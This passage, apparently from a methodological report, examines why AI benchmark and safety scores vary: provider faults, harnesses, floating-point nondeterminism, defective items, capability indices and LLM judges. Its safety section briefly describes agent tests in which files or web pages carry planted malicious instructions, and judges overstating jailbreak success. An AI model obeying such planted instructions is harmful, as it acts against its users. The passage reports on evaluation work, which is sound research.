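The faults were more common with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with the established Qwen3. An evaluator who tests a model in its first week may therefore get a lower score than one who waits a month. But the experiment probably overstates the effect on Epoch AI's published scores, because it counted a request as a wrong answer after three failed retries. For its public results, Epoch AI normally keeps retrying until no errors remain.

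The interface through which a program sends requests to a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI cites a report by the developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 points higher on Tau-bench through MiniMax's own interface than through the common chat format. OpenAI reported that using its newer interface raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%.

Epoch AI says the harness has the single biggest impact on performance, but elsewhere in the same article it calls the provider the biggest factor. Its experiments don't show which is right, because it compared harnesses on SWE-bench Verified and providers on GPQA Diamond and Tau-bench, and did not vary both on the same benchmark. A provider that cuts off long answers, for example, might lower scores only slightly on multiple-choice questions but a great deal on long programming tasks.

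The effect of prompts was less clear. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% under different prompts and temperatures, but this variation was not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when it repeated the test with a single implementation. Someone who had tried only two of the prompts and got 74% and 80% could easily have blamed the prompt for a gap that reruns alone might produce.

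### Why scores vary at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable next token, its answers can differ from run to run. Researchers took about a year to work out why. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each on eight tasks at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. On some tasks the best and worst runs differed by 5 to 15 points. When they ran one of the models, Llama-3-8B, on their own machines without the usual software for speeding up responses, the output was the same every time. This suggested that the serving software caused the differences, but they had removed several features at once and could only guess which one was responsible.

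The variation begins with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. Such errors are usually tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks higher. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer can differ too.

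In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how hardware and batch size (the number of requests the system handles together) affect a model's answers. They ran four models at temperature zero under all twelve combinations of two types of graphics processor, two numbers of processors and three batch sizes, and repeated the experiment with three number formats. In the common BF16 format, which stores 7 bits of a number's fraction, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gave diverging answers to more than 90% of the problems in MATH500. In FP32, which stores 23 bits, its answers diverged on only 2.2%.

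The largest effect on accuracy was on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. In BF16, the same model's scores had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the twelve combinations, compared with 1.04 points on the 500 problems of MATH500. In FP32, its AIME'24 scores did not vary. A standard deviation of 9.15 points is about what would result from deciding each of the 30 problems by a coin toss, and twelve normally distributed scores with that standard deviation typically span about 30 points. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only twelve scores, and the true value could be anywhere from about 6.5 to 15.5 points. The two models that did not produce long reasoning varied much less on AIME'24, with standard deviations below two points.

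Yuan and colleagues attributed the changing order of addition partly to the timing of parallel threads, small streams of work that a processor runs at the same time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quotes this explanation and tests it. The company multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time. If thread timing had affected the order of addition in this calculation, the results should have varied.

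It then changed the batch size. One row of a matrix gave a different result when the processor handled it alone than when it was in a batch with 2,047 others, because the software splits up the additions differently for small and large batches. On a public server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using the model. A user therefore sees random variation, even though the server would repeat its calculation exactly if it received all the same requests again.

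Thinking Machines Lab confirmed this by removing the suspected cause. It asked a Qwen3 model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and eight with "New York City". The lab then rewrote the software so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical. The new software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

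This is strong evidence about batch size, but the experiment used only one prompt and measured differences in wording, not accuracy. The fix also does not address differences between types of processor, so it would not remove all the variation that Yuan and colleagues found.

Fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem either. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the random choice of tokens, and that removing numerical differences requires changes to the serving software. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes these differences as shifts in token probabilities, which could also affect performance above temperature zero. Averaging over many runs seems to remove much of the resulting variation. When Yuan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and averaged 64 runs, the reasoning model's AIME'24 scores in BF16 had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points across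 six hardware and batch settings. The standard deviation in FP32 was slightly higher, at 0.7 points, so the more precise format had no visible advantage with that much averaging.

### Defective items

Someone has to examine the items to find faults that every set-up shares. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The audit found serious defects in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

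In 49 of these tasks, the automatic tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to change a tool that draws diagrams of code, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned. A correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One of these tasks was based on a software update that fixed three faults, but its description covered only one. The remaining seven tasks had other defects.

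The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, well above the 5% to 10% error rate that Epoch AI had estimated earlier. This share is a minimum, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. The audit was also more likely to find defects that lower scores than defects that raise them. Tests that accept wrong solutions would mostly affect tasks that models appear to solve, and OpenAI left those out.

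A defective task can affect some models more than others. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning text included the fact that a version of the software had introduced this parameter, which suggests that the model had learned about the change during training. On a 500-task benchmark, 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, so a model that had seen the original fixes could score several points higher than one that hadn't, without being a better programmer.

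In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. After a human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, for a total of 42%, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models but the rankings stayed similar. The errors had therefore acted mostly as a bias shared by all models.

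### Four ways to treat a known cause

After finding a cause, an evaluator can fix it, correct the score for it, vary it and average the results, or state it as a condition of the score. The best choice depends on what the score is meant to estimate.

Evaluators should fix a cause of score differences when it is a fault on any reasonable view of what the test is meant to measure, such as rejected requests or wrong answer keys in a mathematics test. They should apply the fix to every model they compare, including those whose scores looked plausible, and give the corrected test a new version number. After upgrading its SWE-bench Verified evaluation, Epoch AI re-evaluated key models, and its main graph shows only results from the new version onwards.

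Sometimes an evaluator can't fix a fault or repeat the test, but can estimate how much the fault changed the score. Suppose a model solves 640 of 1,000 items and another 40 fail because of provider errors. If the errors were random, the model's accuracy is about 640/960, or 66.7%. But long answers may be more likely to fail, and they often belong to harder items. Without assuming the errors were random, the evaluator knows only that the model would have solved between 64% and 68% of the items. If she publishes a corrected score, she also has to include the correction's uncertainty. When the correction has an independent standard error u, the squared standard error of the score goes from SE² to SE² + u².

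Epoch AI used similar bounds when it excluded 16 SWE-bench Verified tasks that did not run reliably on its system. In the worst case, a model that solved all the other tasks and none of these would gain 3.2 points from the exclusion. The real effect is probably much smaller, since models on the public leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16 at least once. Excluding all 16 would change GPT-5 Mini's leaderboard score only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

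Averaging scores across different conditions is suitable when the evaluator can't control those conditions, such as server traffic, or when they will vary as people use the model. Anthropic recommends running public coding tests at several times and on several days. For numerical variation, Yuan and colleagues recommend doing several runs above temperature zero and reporting error bars. If the evaluator can do only one run at temperature zero, they recommend using FP32. Averaging is not suitable for faults, such as a provider cutting answers short.

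Some settings are part of the task, and evaluators should report them with the score. They include the harness, the tools, the token limit and, on Terminal-Bench, any memory allowance large enough to make new strategies possible. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the memory reserved for a container and the limit at which the system kills it. It recommends setting the two close enough that the scores at each are within noise of each other. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this allows a limit of three times the recommended amount.

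This rule is weak because a small test is so noisy that almost any limit would pass. A benchmark's maintainers could instead decide in advance the largest difference they would accept, such as one point, and run enough attempts to show that the real difference is smaller.

The same cause of score differences, such as the harness, can need different treatment in different tests. Epoch AI suggests using a standard harness to compare models and the leading commercial products to measure what the best systems can do. Either way, the evaluator should name the harness beside the score. To make a claim about a model that holds under any harness, she has to test it with different harnesses instead of just one.

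## Do the residuals contain real differences between models?

Using the same harness for every AI model and fixing faulty test items removes differences that come from the test. Some of the remaining variance may reflect real differences between the AI models. If one is better at coding than its scores on other benchmarks suggest, an error model that gives each AI model a single ability level will count that strength as unexplained variance. Researchers disagree about how much of this variance reflects skill, because similarities within AI model families and gaps in the data can produce similar patterns.

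### Predicting a score from one ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks into one number for each AI model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. The formula is

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the AI model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. An AI model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores rise from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of abilities. The formula resembles the mixed models with item effects described earlier, but with whole benchmarks in place of items.

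The residual is the observed score minus the predicted one. Suppose an AI model has an ability of 2.4 and takes a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 3. The formula predicts a score of 1/(1 + e^(−1.2)), or 76.9%. If the AI model scores 69%, its residual is −7.9 points. With 500 items, the standard error is about 2.1 points, so the choice of items and rerun variation are unlikely to explain the residual. The AI model may lack a skill the benchmark requires, but an unfavourable harness or a poor estimate of the benchmark's difficulty or slope could produce the same residual.

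The curve relating ability to score flattens near 0% and 100%, as with log-odds, so a two-point residual at a predicted score of 95% corresponds to the same difference in ability as a residual of about ten points at 50%.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The predictions explained an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. In cross-validation, which tests predictions on scores left out of the fit, the mean squared error was 0.0098, equivalent to a typical miss of about ten points.

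A ten-point miss is larger than reruns and different harnesses are likely to produce. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) cites earlier work in which reruns shifted scores by one to three points and different harnesses shifted them by more than five. If the standard deviation were three points from reruns and five from harnesses, together they would account for 34 of the average squared miss of 98. Part of the rest is estimation error, because the fit has 253 free parameters, or about one for every five scores. Differences in skill between models could explain some of what remains.

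The residuals show some patterns by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests the use of images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic focuses more on code and Google DeepMind more on multimodal tasks.

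### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for such patterns across all the benchmarks at once. This method combines the scores into weighted sums called components. The first component captures as much of the variance as a single weighted sum can, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variance as possible.

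Epoch AI analyzed benchmarks created since 2023 and AI models with at least eight scores. If a model was tested at several reasoning settings, only its best score counted. The first component captured about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so it looks like general ability. Epoch AI then used parallel analysis, which compares the components with those of random data of the same shape. The second component was borderline, and the rest were no larger than noise would produce.

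The benchmarks with the largest positive weights on the second component require an agent to do office work, operate a computer or run a factory in a video game. Those with the largest negative weights test video understanding, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so the component became known as "Claudiness".

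This result is less striking than it looks, because successive Claude models share a developer and probably much of their training. If their residuals are strongly correlated, the top five places are closer to one observation than to five. A random order would put five Claude models at the top of a large table about once in 3,000 times if a fifth of the models were Claude models, but that calculation treats the five as independent.

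Epoch AI also filled in missing scores, using a weighted average from the five most similar AI models for each one. If some of those are Claude models, the filled-in score for another Claude model will be Claude-like, which makes the component look stronger than the measured scores justify. A strict comparison would delete the same cells from the random data and fill them in the same way.

Epoch AI makes only modest claims about the component's statistical significance, and relies partly on its fit with what people already believed about Anthropic's priorities. Epoch AI also points out that a first component may dominate because one underlying ability improves performance on everything, or because developers improve many separate skills at the same time to meet customer demand. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. If the second explanation is right, residuals partly reflect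 where each developer has put its effort, so they could change when its priorities do.

### Several abilities, or a general one with additions

A statistical model can give each AI model several abilities. The predicted score then depends on a weighted sum,

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … − d))),

where the θs are the AI model's abilities, the a's are the benchmark's weights on them, called loadings, and d sets its difficulty. A coding benchmark might have a large loading on one ability and a small loading on another. This flexibility has a cost, because different combinations of abilities and loadings can give the same predictions.

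In 2026 a Bayesian extension of Epoch's index used four abilities and added groups of human test-takers. Only 6% of the table of scores was filled, and repeated fits to the same data produced different sets of abilities. The fits agreed only after the researchers assumed that human experts do at least as well as less skilled people on every ability, and that a new release in a model family probably improves on the last.

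The four abilities were solving abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and answering older question sets. The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than a single ability did. But the benchmarks that best define the fourth ability were last run on AI models from mid-2024 or earlier, so that ability may partly reflect when people ran each benchmark. Even with both assumptions, four of ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller AI models differently on agentic work. Including human scores also makes separate abilities easier to find, because people do well on puzzles that are hard for AI models, but this is weak evidence of how AI models differ from each other.

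A bifactor model is more restrictive. It gives each AI model one general ability, g, and, for each benchmark, a specific ability unrelated to g. Two AI models can then get the same score on a benchmark, one through high general ability and the other through a strength specific to it.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared this structure with five others. It used more than 4,000 AI models' answers to individual items on six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The table gives two measures for each structure. RMSEA measures how badly a structure reproduces the observed correlations between items, so lower is better. AUC is the chance that a held-out correct answer gets a higher predicted probability of being correct than a held-out wrong one.

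| Structure | Abilities | RMSEA | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One per benchmark, unrelated to each other | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| Single factor | One for all items | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | One per benchmark, all influenced by a general one | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | One per benchmark, free to correlate | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | A general one, plus unrelated specific ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
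| Correlated bifactor | A general one, plus specific ones free to correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The correlated bifactor model has the lowest RMSEA but predicts held-out answers much worse than most of the others, which is a sign of overfitting. Independent factors predict well, because an AI model's ability on a benchmark helps predict its other answers on the same benchmark, but they can't explain why the benchmarks correlate. The ordinary bifactor model does well on both measures, and Hardy and colleagues chose it for the rest of their analysis.

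They then divided the variance of the benchmark scores among named sources, as in a generalizability study. The benchmark accounted for 43%, because some benchmarks are harder than others. The contributor who submitted the AI model accounted for 8.6%, compared with 4.2% for the model's architecture and 1.9% for its type of tuning or deployment. "Contributor" covers many unrecorded choices, such as the training data and the tuning recipe, so the specific cause of the 8.6% is unknown.

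The last step, a latent regression, predicted the abilities themselves from an AI model's size and tuning while allowing for differences between contributors. General ability rose reliably with size. The ability specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions, hardly changed with size but was much higher in AI models tuned to follow instructions. A statistical model with only one ability would leave that advantage as an unexplained residual, but here instruction tuning plausibly explains it. However, the data are observational and come from open models, many of which are modified copies of a few originals.

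When Hardy and colleagues ranked the AI models by general ability alone, their ranking correlated at 0.86 with the official one. About 90% of the models in the top 10% stayed there, but only one of those in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Small residuals can change which models rank highest even when they barely affect the ranking as a whole.

### Items that favour one group

The same question arises for single items. Differential item functioning occurs when test-takers of equal overall ability have different chances of solving an item, depending on the group they belong to. In the log-odds form used earlier, the chance p of a correct answer for an AI model in one group satisfies

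ln(p/(1 − p)) = θ − β − δ,

and for the other group δ is zero. If an item's difficulty β equals the ability θ of two AI models and δ is 0.85, one solves the item 50% of the time and the other 30%. On another item δ might be −0.85, which gives 50% and 70%. The two shifts cancel in the total score, so the AI models look identical unless someone compares their answers item by item.

To find such items, an evaluator estimates each model's ability from other items she believes are free of shifts. She then checks whether one group does better on the suspect item than its ability predicts. School testing uses large numbers of pupils for this, but a model family may have only ten members. With ten models in each group and one answer from each, the difference between 50% and 30% correct has a standard error of 21 points. A benchmark of 1,000 items would also produce about 50 false alarms at the usual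 5% threshold. Sorting the items by skill in advance and testing each skill's items together is more practical.

*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, calls the use of this method across model families "still nascent". *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applied the method to translations instead. Relative to overall ability in each language, an average of 48% of MGSM's mathematics problems and 32% of MMLU's items were significantly easier or harder than in English. Across both benchmarks, the average shift in difficulty would change a 50% chance of success by about 22 percentage points.

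A mistranslated problem would produce a shift, and so would a real weakness in reading Swahili, so a shift alone does not show whether the item is defective. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) studied 42,180 items from American school tests and trained language models to predict the shifts from the items' wording. Many of the words associated with shifts belonged to minor topics that the test designers had included on purpose. Removing those items would have made the groups look more alike by narrowing what the test measured.

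### Skill profiles or artefacts?

Some researchers think reports should show these patterns as skill profiles. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) uses factor analysis to separate what several tasks have in common from the noise in each, and treats the shared dimensions as skills. A buyer would learn more from a profile than from a single index. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

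One reason to doubt that the residuals contain real differences between models is that studies find different numbers of skills. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor in scores from 156 AI models on ten benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* found that two dimensions were enough for a table of 84 AI models and 133 benchmarks. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that *From Benchmarks to Skills* found eight dimensions, with 60 AI models and 44 benchmarks.

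The rule for keeping a factor explains part of this. The eight-factor analysis used Kaiser's rule, which keeps any factor that explains more variance than a single benchmark does, and a threshold for the total variance explained. Random scores for 60 AI models on 44 benchmarks would produce about 18 factors that pass Kaiser's rule. Real scores would produce fewer by chance, because general ability accounts for so much of the variance, but passing the rule is still poor evidence that a skill exists.

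Even general ability may partly reflect model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed 19 groups of reasoning tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. One factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance, and models with more parameters tended to score higher on it. After Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size doesn't explain the remaining correlation, which may partly reflect skill.

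The sizes of leading commercial models are mostly secret, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. He used the 96 configurations (AI models at a particular reasoning setting) on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard that had scores on all twelve benchmarks he chose. Adjusting for date reduced the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the reduction included zero. Adjusting for date also removes real progress, since newer models are usually better.

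The range of release dates also affects simpler statistics. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks (0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories). It warns that benchmarks covering many years will tend to agree more, because AI models released far apart rank the same way on almost any test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that one component explained 90% of the variance on five benchmarks, but only 19 models had scores on all five. With so few models, that figure may reflect which ones people happened to test as much as the structure of ability.

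The factors also depend on whether scores are transformed. When Kearns applied a logistic transformation, two factors of similar size replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41% and 37% of the shared variance. In Zhu's data, a similar transformation raised the dominant factor's share to 92%. A skill profile that appears only with the transformation, or only without it, is not ready to report.

### Testing whether a pattern is real

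A real skill should help predict scores that played no part in identifying it. Zhu left out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, focusing on four benchmarks of paid professional or agentic work. An average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variance in the left-out scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but statistically significant, and it remained when he kept only one configuration of each model.

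Yet parallel analysis of the same data supported only one factor. Zhu argues that the results differ because a factor must stand out against random data to pass parallel analysis, while a small gain in accuracy is enough to pass the prediction test. The three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, so the result is not evidence of a separate professional skill. The gain also depended on the method. Predictions based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall, were better with the single index.

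Residuals can be predictable without reflecting real differences between models. If a token limit cuts off one developer's models on every agentic benchmark, their low residuals on one will predict low residuals on the next. A stricter test would leave out all of a developer's models while estimating the factors, so that the predictions can't rely on closely related models. Kearns also made prediction harder, by fitting on the lowest 80% of scores for a left-out task and predicting the highest 20%. His method beat principal components on 12 of 19 tasks, but if each comparison were a coin toss, it would win at least 12 of them 18% of the time.

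Researchers can shuffle data to check how much structure a method finds when there is none. Hardy and colleagues randomly reassigned items to benchmarks and refitted their statistical models. The flexible models still fitted well, so a good fit does not show that each benchmark measures a separate skill. Ho and colleagues used random groupings to test whether developers tune their AI models to popular benchmarks. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results developers had published than on others. For comparison, leading AI models gain about 0.55 units a year. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large, with an average p-value of 0.22.

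New model releases can test whether a pattern in the residuals is real, because no one can fit their scores in advance. Epoch AI now calculates separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. For each, it keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates ability from that domain's benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*). Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude's advantage in software engineering had lasted through most generations, which suggests it is durable. The weakness in mathematics may be fading, since the mathematics indices of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general indices. A report that calls Claude weak at mathematics could therefore soon be out of date. A domain index can rest on as few as two benchmarks, so small gaps deserve little weight.

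Repeated tests put an upper limit on how much of the residual variance any skill profile could explain. Suppose the residuals on a benchmark have a standard deviation of five points across AI models, or a variance of 25. If reruns have a standard deviation of two points, rerun variation accounts for 4 of the 25, and differences between the AI models could explain at most 84% of the residual variance. But if each score came from a different evaluator, and differences between their set-ups added a standard deviation of four points, another 16 of the 25 would come from the set-ups, and the limit would fall to 20%. Rerunning the tests in one harness would not reveal this set-up variation, so the repeats have to vary everything that varied when the original scores were collected.

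## Why are differences in safety results harder to explain?

Safety evaluations measure how often an AI model does something harmful, such as helping with fraud or passing on a password. Evaluators can rarely use an answer key to determine whether a response was harmful, so they rely on a judge, usually another AI model. They need to know how much of the difference between two safety results could come from the judging before they attribute it to the models tested.

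### Judges and their instructions

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* suggests that judging could produce most of a gap in safety scores. Messing gave 36 prompts from the AILuminate benchmark to four AI models and kept 141 of their responses. Three judge models rated each response under five differently worded instructions, with eight repeats. They rated 94% of the responses safe, so nearly all the disagreement was about a few borderline cases.

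| Source | Share of the variance of the average score |
|---|---|
| Some judges are stricter overall | 43.8% |
| Items differ within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagree about particular items | 16.7% |
| Judges react differently to the wording of their instructions | 12.4% |
| Wording has the same effect on all judges | Under 0.5% |

The three terms that involve judges add up to 73%. When Messing left out one judge at a time, they still made up 68% to 83%, so the high total was not due to a single unusual judge.

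The small figure for wording can mislead because these shares describe an average over three judges and five wordings, while most safety benchmarks use one of each. By the projection formula given earlier, using one judge and one wording triples the first and third terms in the table and multiplies the 12.4% term by fifteen, so that term would make up nearly half of the variance. Rewording the instructions made some judges stricter and others more lenient. These shifts mostly cancelled out across the panel, but the full effect remains when an evaluator uses a single judge.

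Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured how the wording of one judge's instructions affected safety scores. Six AI models each answered the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same answers using twelve prompts that all defined harm in the same way. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and the average range across the six models was 13.4 percentage points. Most of this variation came from small changes in phrasing. For instance, prompts that called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" tended to give higher rates than prompts that called it a "senior AI safety evaluator", although the prompts also differed in other phrases.

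The effect was concentrated in copyright requests, which make up a quarter of HarmBench. Their harmful rate moved by 39.6 points, enough to shift the overall rate by about ten. The other six categories together could have shifted it by less than three. On chemical and biological requests the range was 4.3 points, which is still large compared with an average harmful rate of 5.5%. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also found that judges were less reliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance than on explicit harms such as violence.

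A judge's severity matters less for a ranking than for an absolute score. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five AI models judged one another on MindEval, which scores simulated mental-health conversations from 1 to 5 for qualities that include safety. One small Qwen model averaged 3.38 from one judge and 1.69 from another, yet four of the five judges ranked the models in the same order. A buyer choosing between the models could have used almost any of these judges, but a decision about whether the Qwen model was safe enough would have depended on which judge scored it. Many safety results are absolute claims of this kind, so the judge's severity doesn't cancel out as it does when models are compared.

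Rankings were less stable on the general questions of MT-Bench. With one judge and one answer per question, differences between judges made up more than 94% of the variance of a model's score. Even with five answers per question, a single judge disagreed with the full panel on the winner about half the time. Rotating the five judges across the answers cut the disagreement rate to 20% without adding judgments.

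A model used as a judge can also give different verdicts on the same pair of answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority, though the median was only 4% to 6% because a few pairs caused most of the reversals. The trials varied the order of the two answers, so some reversals may reflect a preference for whichever came first. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, and the experiment did not involve safety work. Evaluators can reduce this error by asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict. Here, a majority of 11 votes matched the majority of 50 about 95% of the time. Repeated votes don't correct a judge that is consistently too strict, however, and the two judges' majority verdicts agreed on only 76% of the pairs.

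### Why agreement does not show that judges are right

An evaluator might use a panel of judges and trust only their unanimous verdicts. This works well if the judges make mistakes independently. Nine such judges, each right 68% of the time, would all be wrong on far fewer than one item in 1,000.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this using nine AI models from seven families as judges. Each judge had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and the most common human label counted as correct. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong.

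The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is approximately

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli found a φ of 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or 2.6. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges were worth about 3.5, and neither model family nor style of prompt fully explained the errors they shared.

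Kohli chose a third of the items because people strongly disagreed about them, so some "wrong" verdicts may be reasonable readings, and the share of unanimous errors could be lower on clearer tasks. The arithmetic still applies to any panel whose members share training data and tendencies. A bias common to the whole panel becomes part of its average, as Zhu and colleagues note, so rotating judges cannot remove it.

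Detecting a bias that all the judges on a panel share requires labels from outside the panel. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges' verdicts with 6,442 human-verified labels on attacks meant to make AI models misbehave, and found that the judges considerably overstated how often the attacks succeeded. One attack can therefore look more effective than another because it produces text that the judge wrongly marks as harmful.

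### Judges and people in the joint test of agents

Judges tended to err in the other direction when the international network behind the Llama 3.1 pilot tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud or obtain private information. Others were harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. The rest were harmless requests that a careless agent could carry out in an unsafe way. Two judge models and human annotators marked the full record of what each agent did.

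One judge disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the test, puts the averages at about 23% and 28%. The judges were more lenient than people in most languages, but both were stricter in Mandarin. They sometimes passed an agent that began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. The annotators counted this behavior as partial compliance.

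The error a judge adds to the pass rate depends on the balance between its lenient and strict mistakes. On 156 tasks, a 23% disagreement rate is about 36 disagreements. If the judge is too lenient on 18 and too strict on 18, the pass rate is unaffected. If it is too lenient on 27 and too strict on 9, the pass rate is 11.5 points too high, nearly three times the sampling standard error of 4 points. An evaluator should therefore report the two kinds of disagreement separately.

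The human labels are also imperfect. Annotators disagreed about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name, and some were much more willing than others to mark a case as impossible to assess. The pass criteria mixed safety with competence. On the harmless but risky tasks, an agent failed if it refused or couldn't operate the tools. In English, about 30% of attempts at harmless tasks ended in an execution failure. The larger agent passed an average of 46% of tasks and the smaller one 23%, but some of that gap may reflect skill with tools rather than safety.

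The institutes could explain much more about the results of the exercise's capability test, in which two other agents attempted hacking puzzles. They ran ten attempts at each of 119 puzzles and changed one setting at a time. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect, and doubling the limit of 2.5 million tokens produced almost no additional successes. A higher temperature lowered one agent's success rate. The institutes also found virtual machine faults in 13% to 40% of the failed tasks, which may have lowered the scores. All these findings depend on a fixed definition of success, whereas in the fraud and leakage tests the institutes first had to agree on what the agent should have done.

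### No failures in 300 trials

Many safety tests look for behaviour so rare that the evaluator may not see it at all. The usual standard error is then zero, but she can still calculate an upper bound. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

If a model has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate, p, is about 3/n. This follows from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, since ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p and ln 0.05 is about −3. With 300 trials, the bound is 1%. To lower it to one failure in 10,000, the evaluator would need 30,000 trials without a failure.

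The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 trials are 30 scenarios with ten rewordings each. If the model responds the same way to all ten versions of a scenario, the evaluator has only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10%.

The calculated bound also assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of those the model will receive in use. Suppose 10% of real use consists of long conversations, which the test leaves out, and the model fails in 15% of them. Its overall failure rate is then at least 1.5%. Testing ten thousand more short prompts without a failure would lower the calculated bound to 0.03%, but the overall failure rate would still be at least 1.5%.

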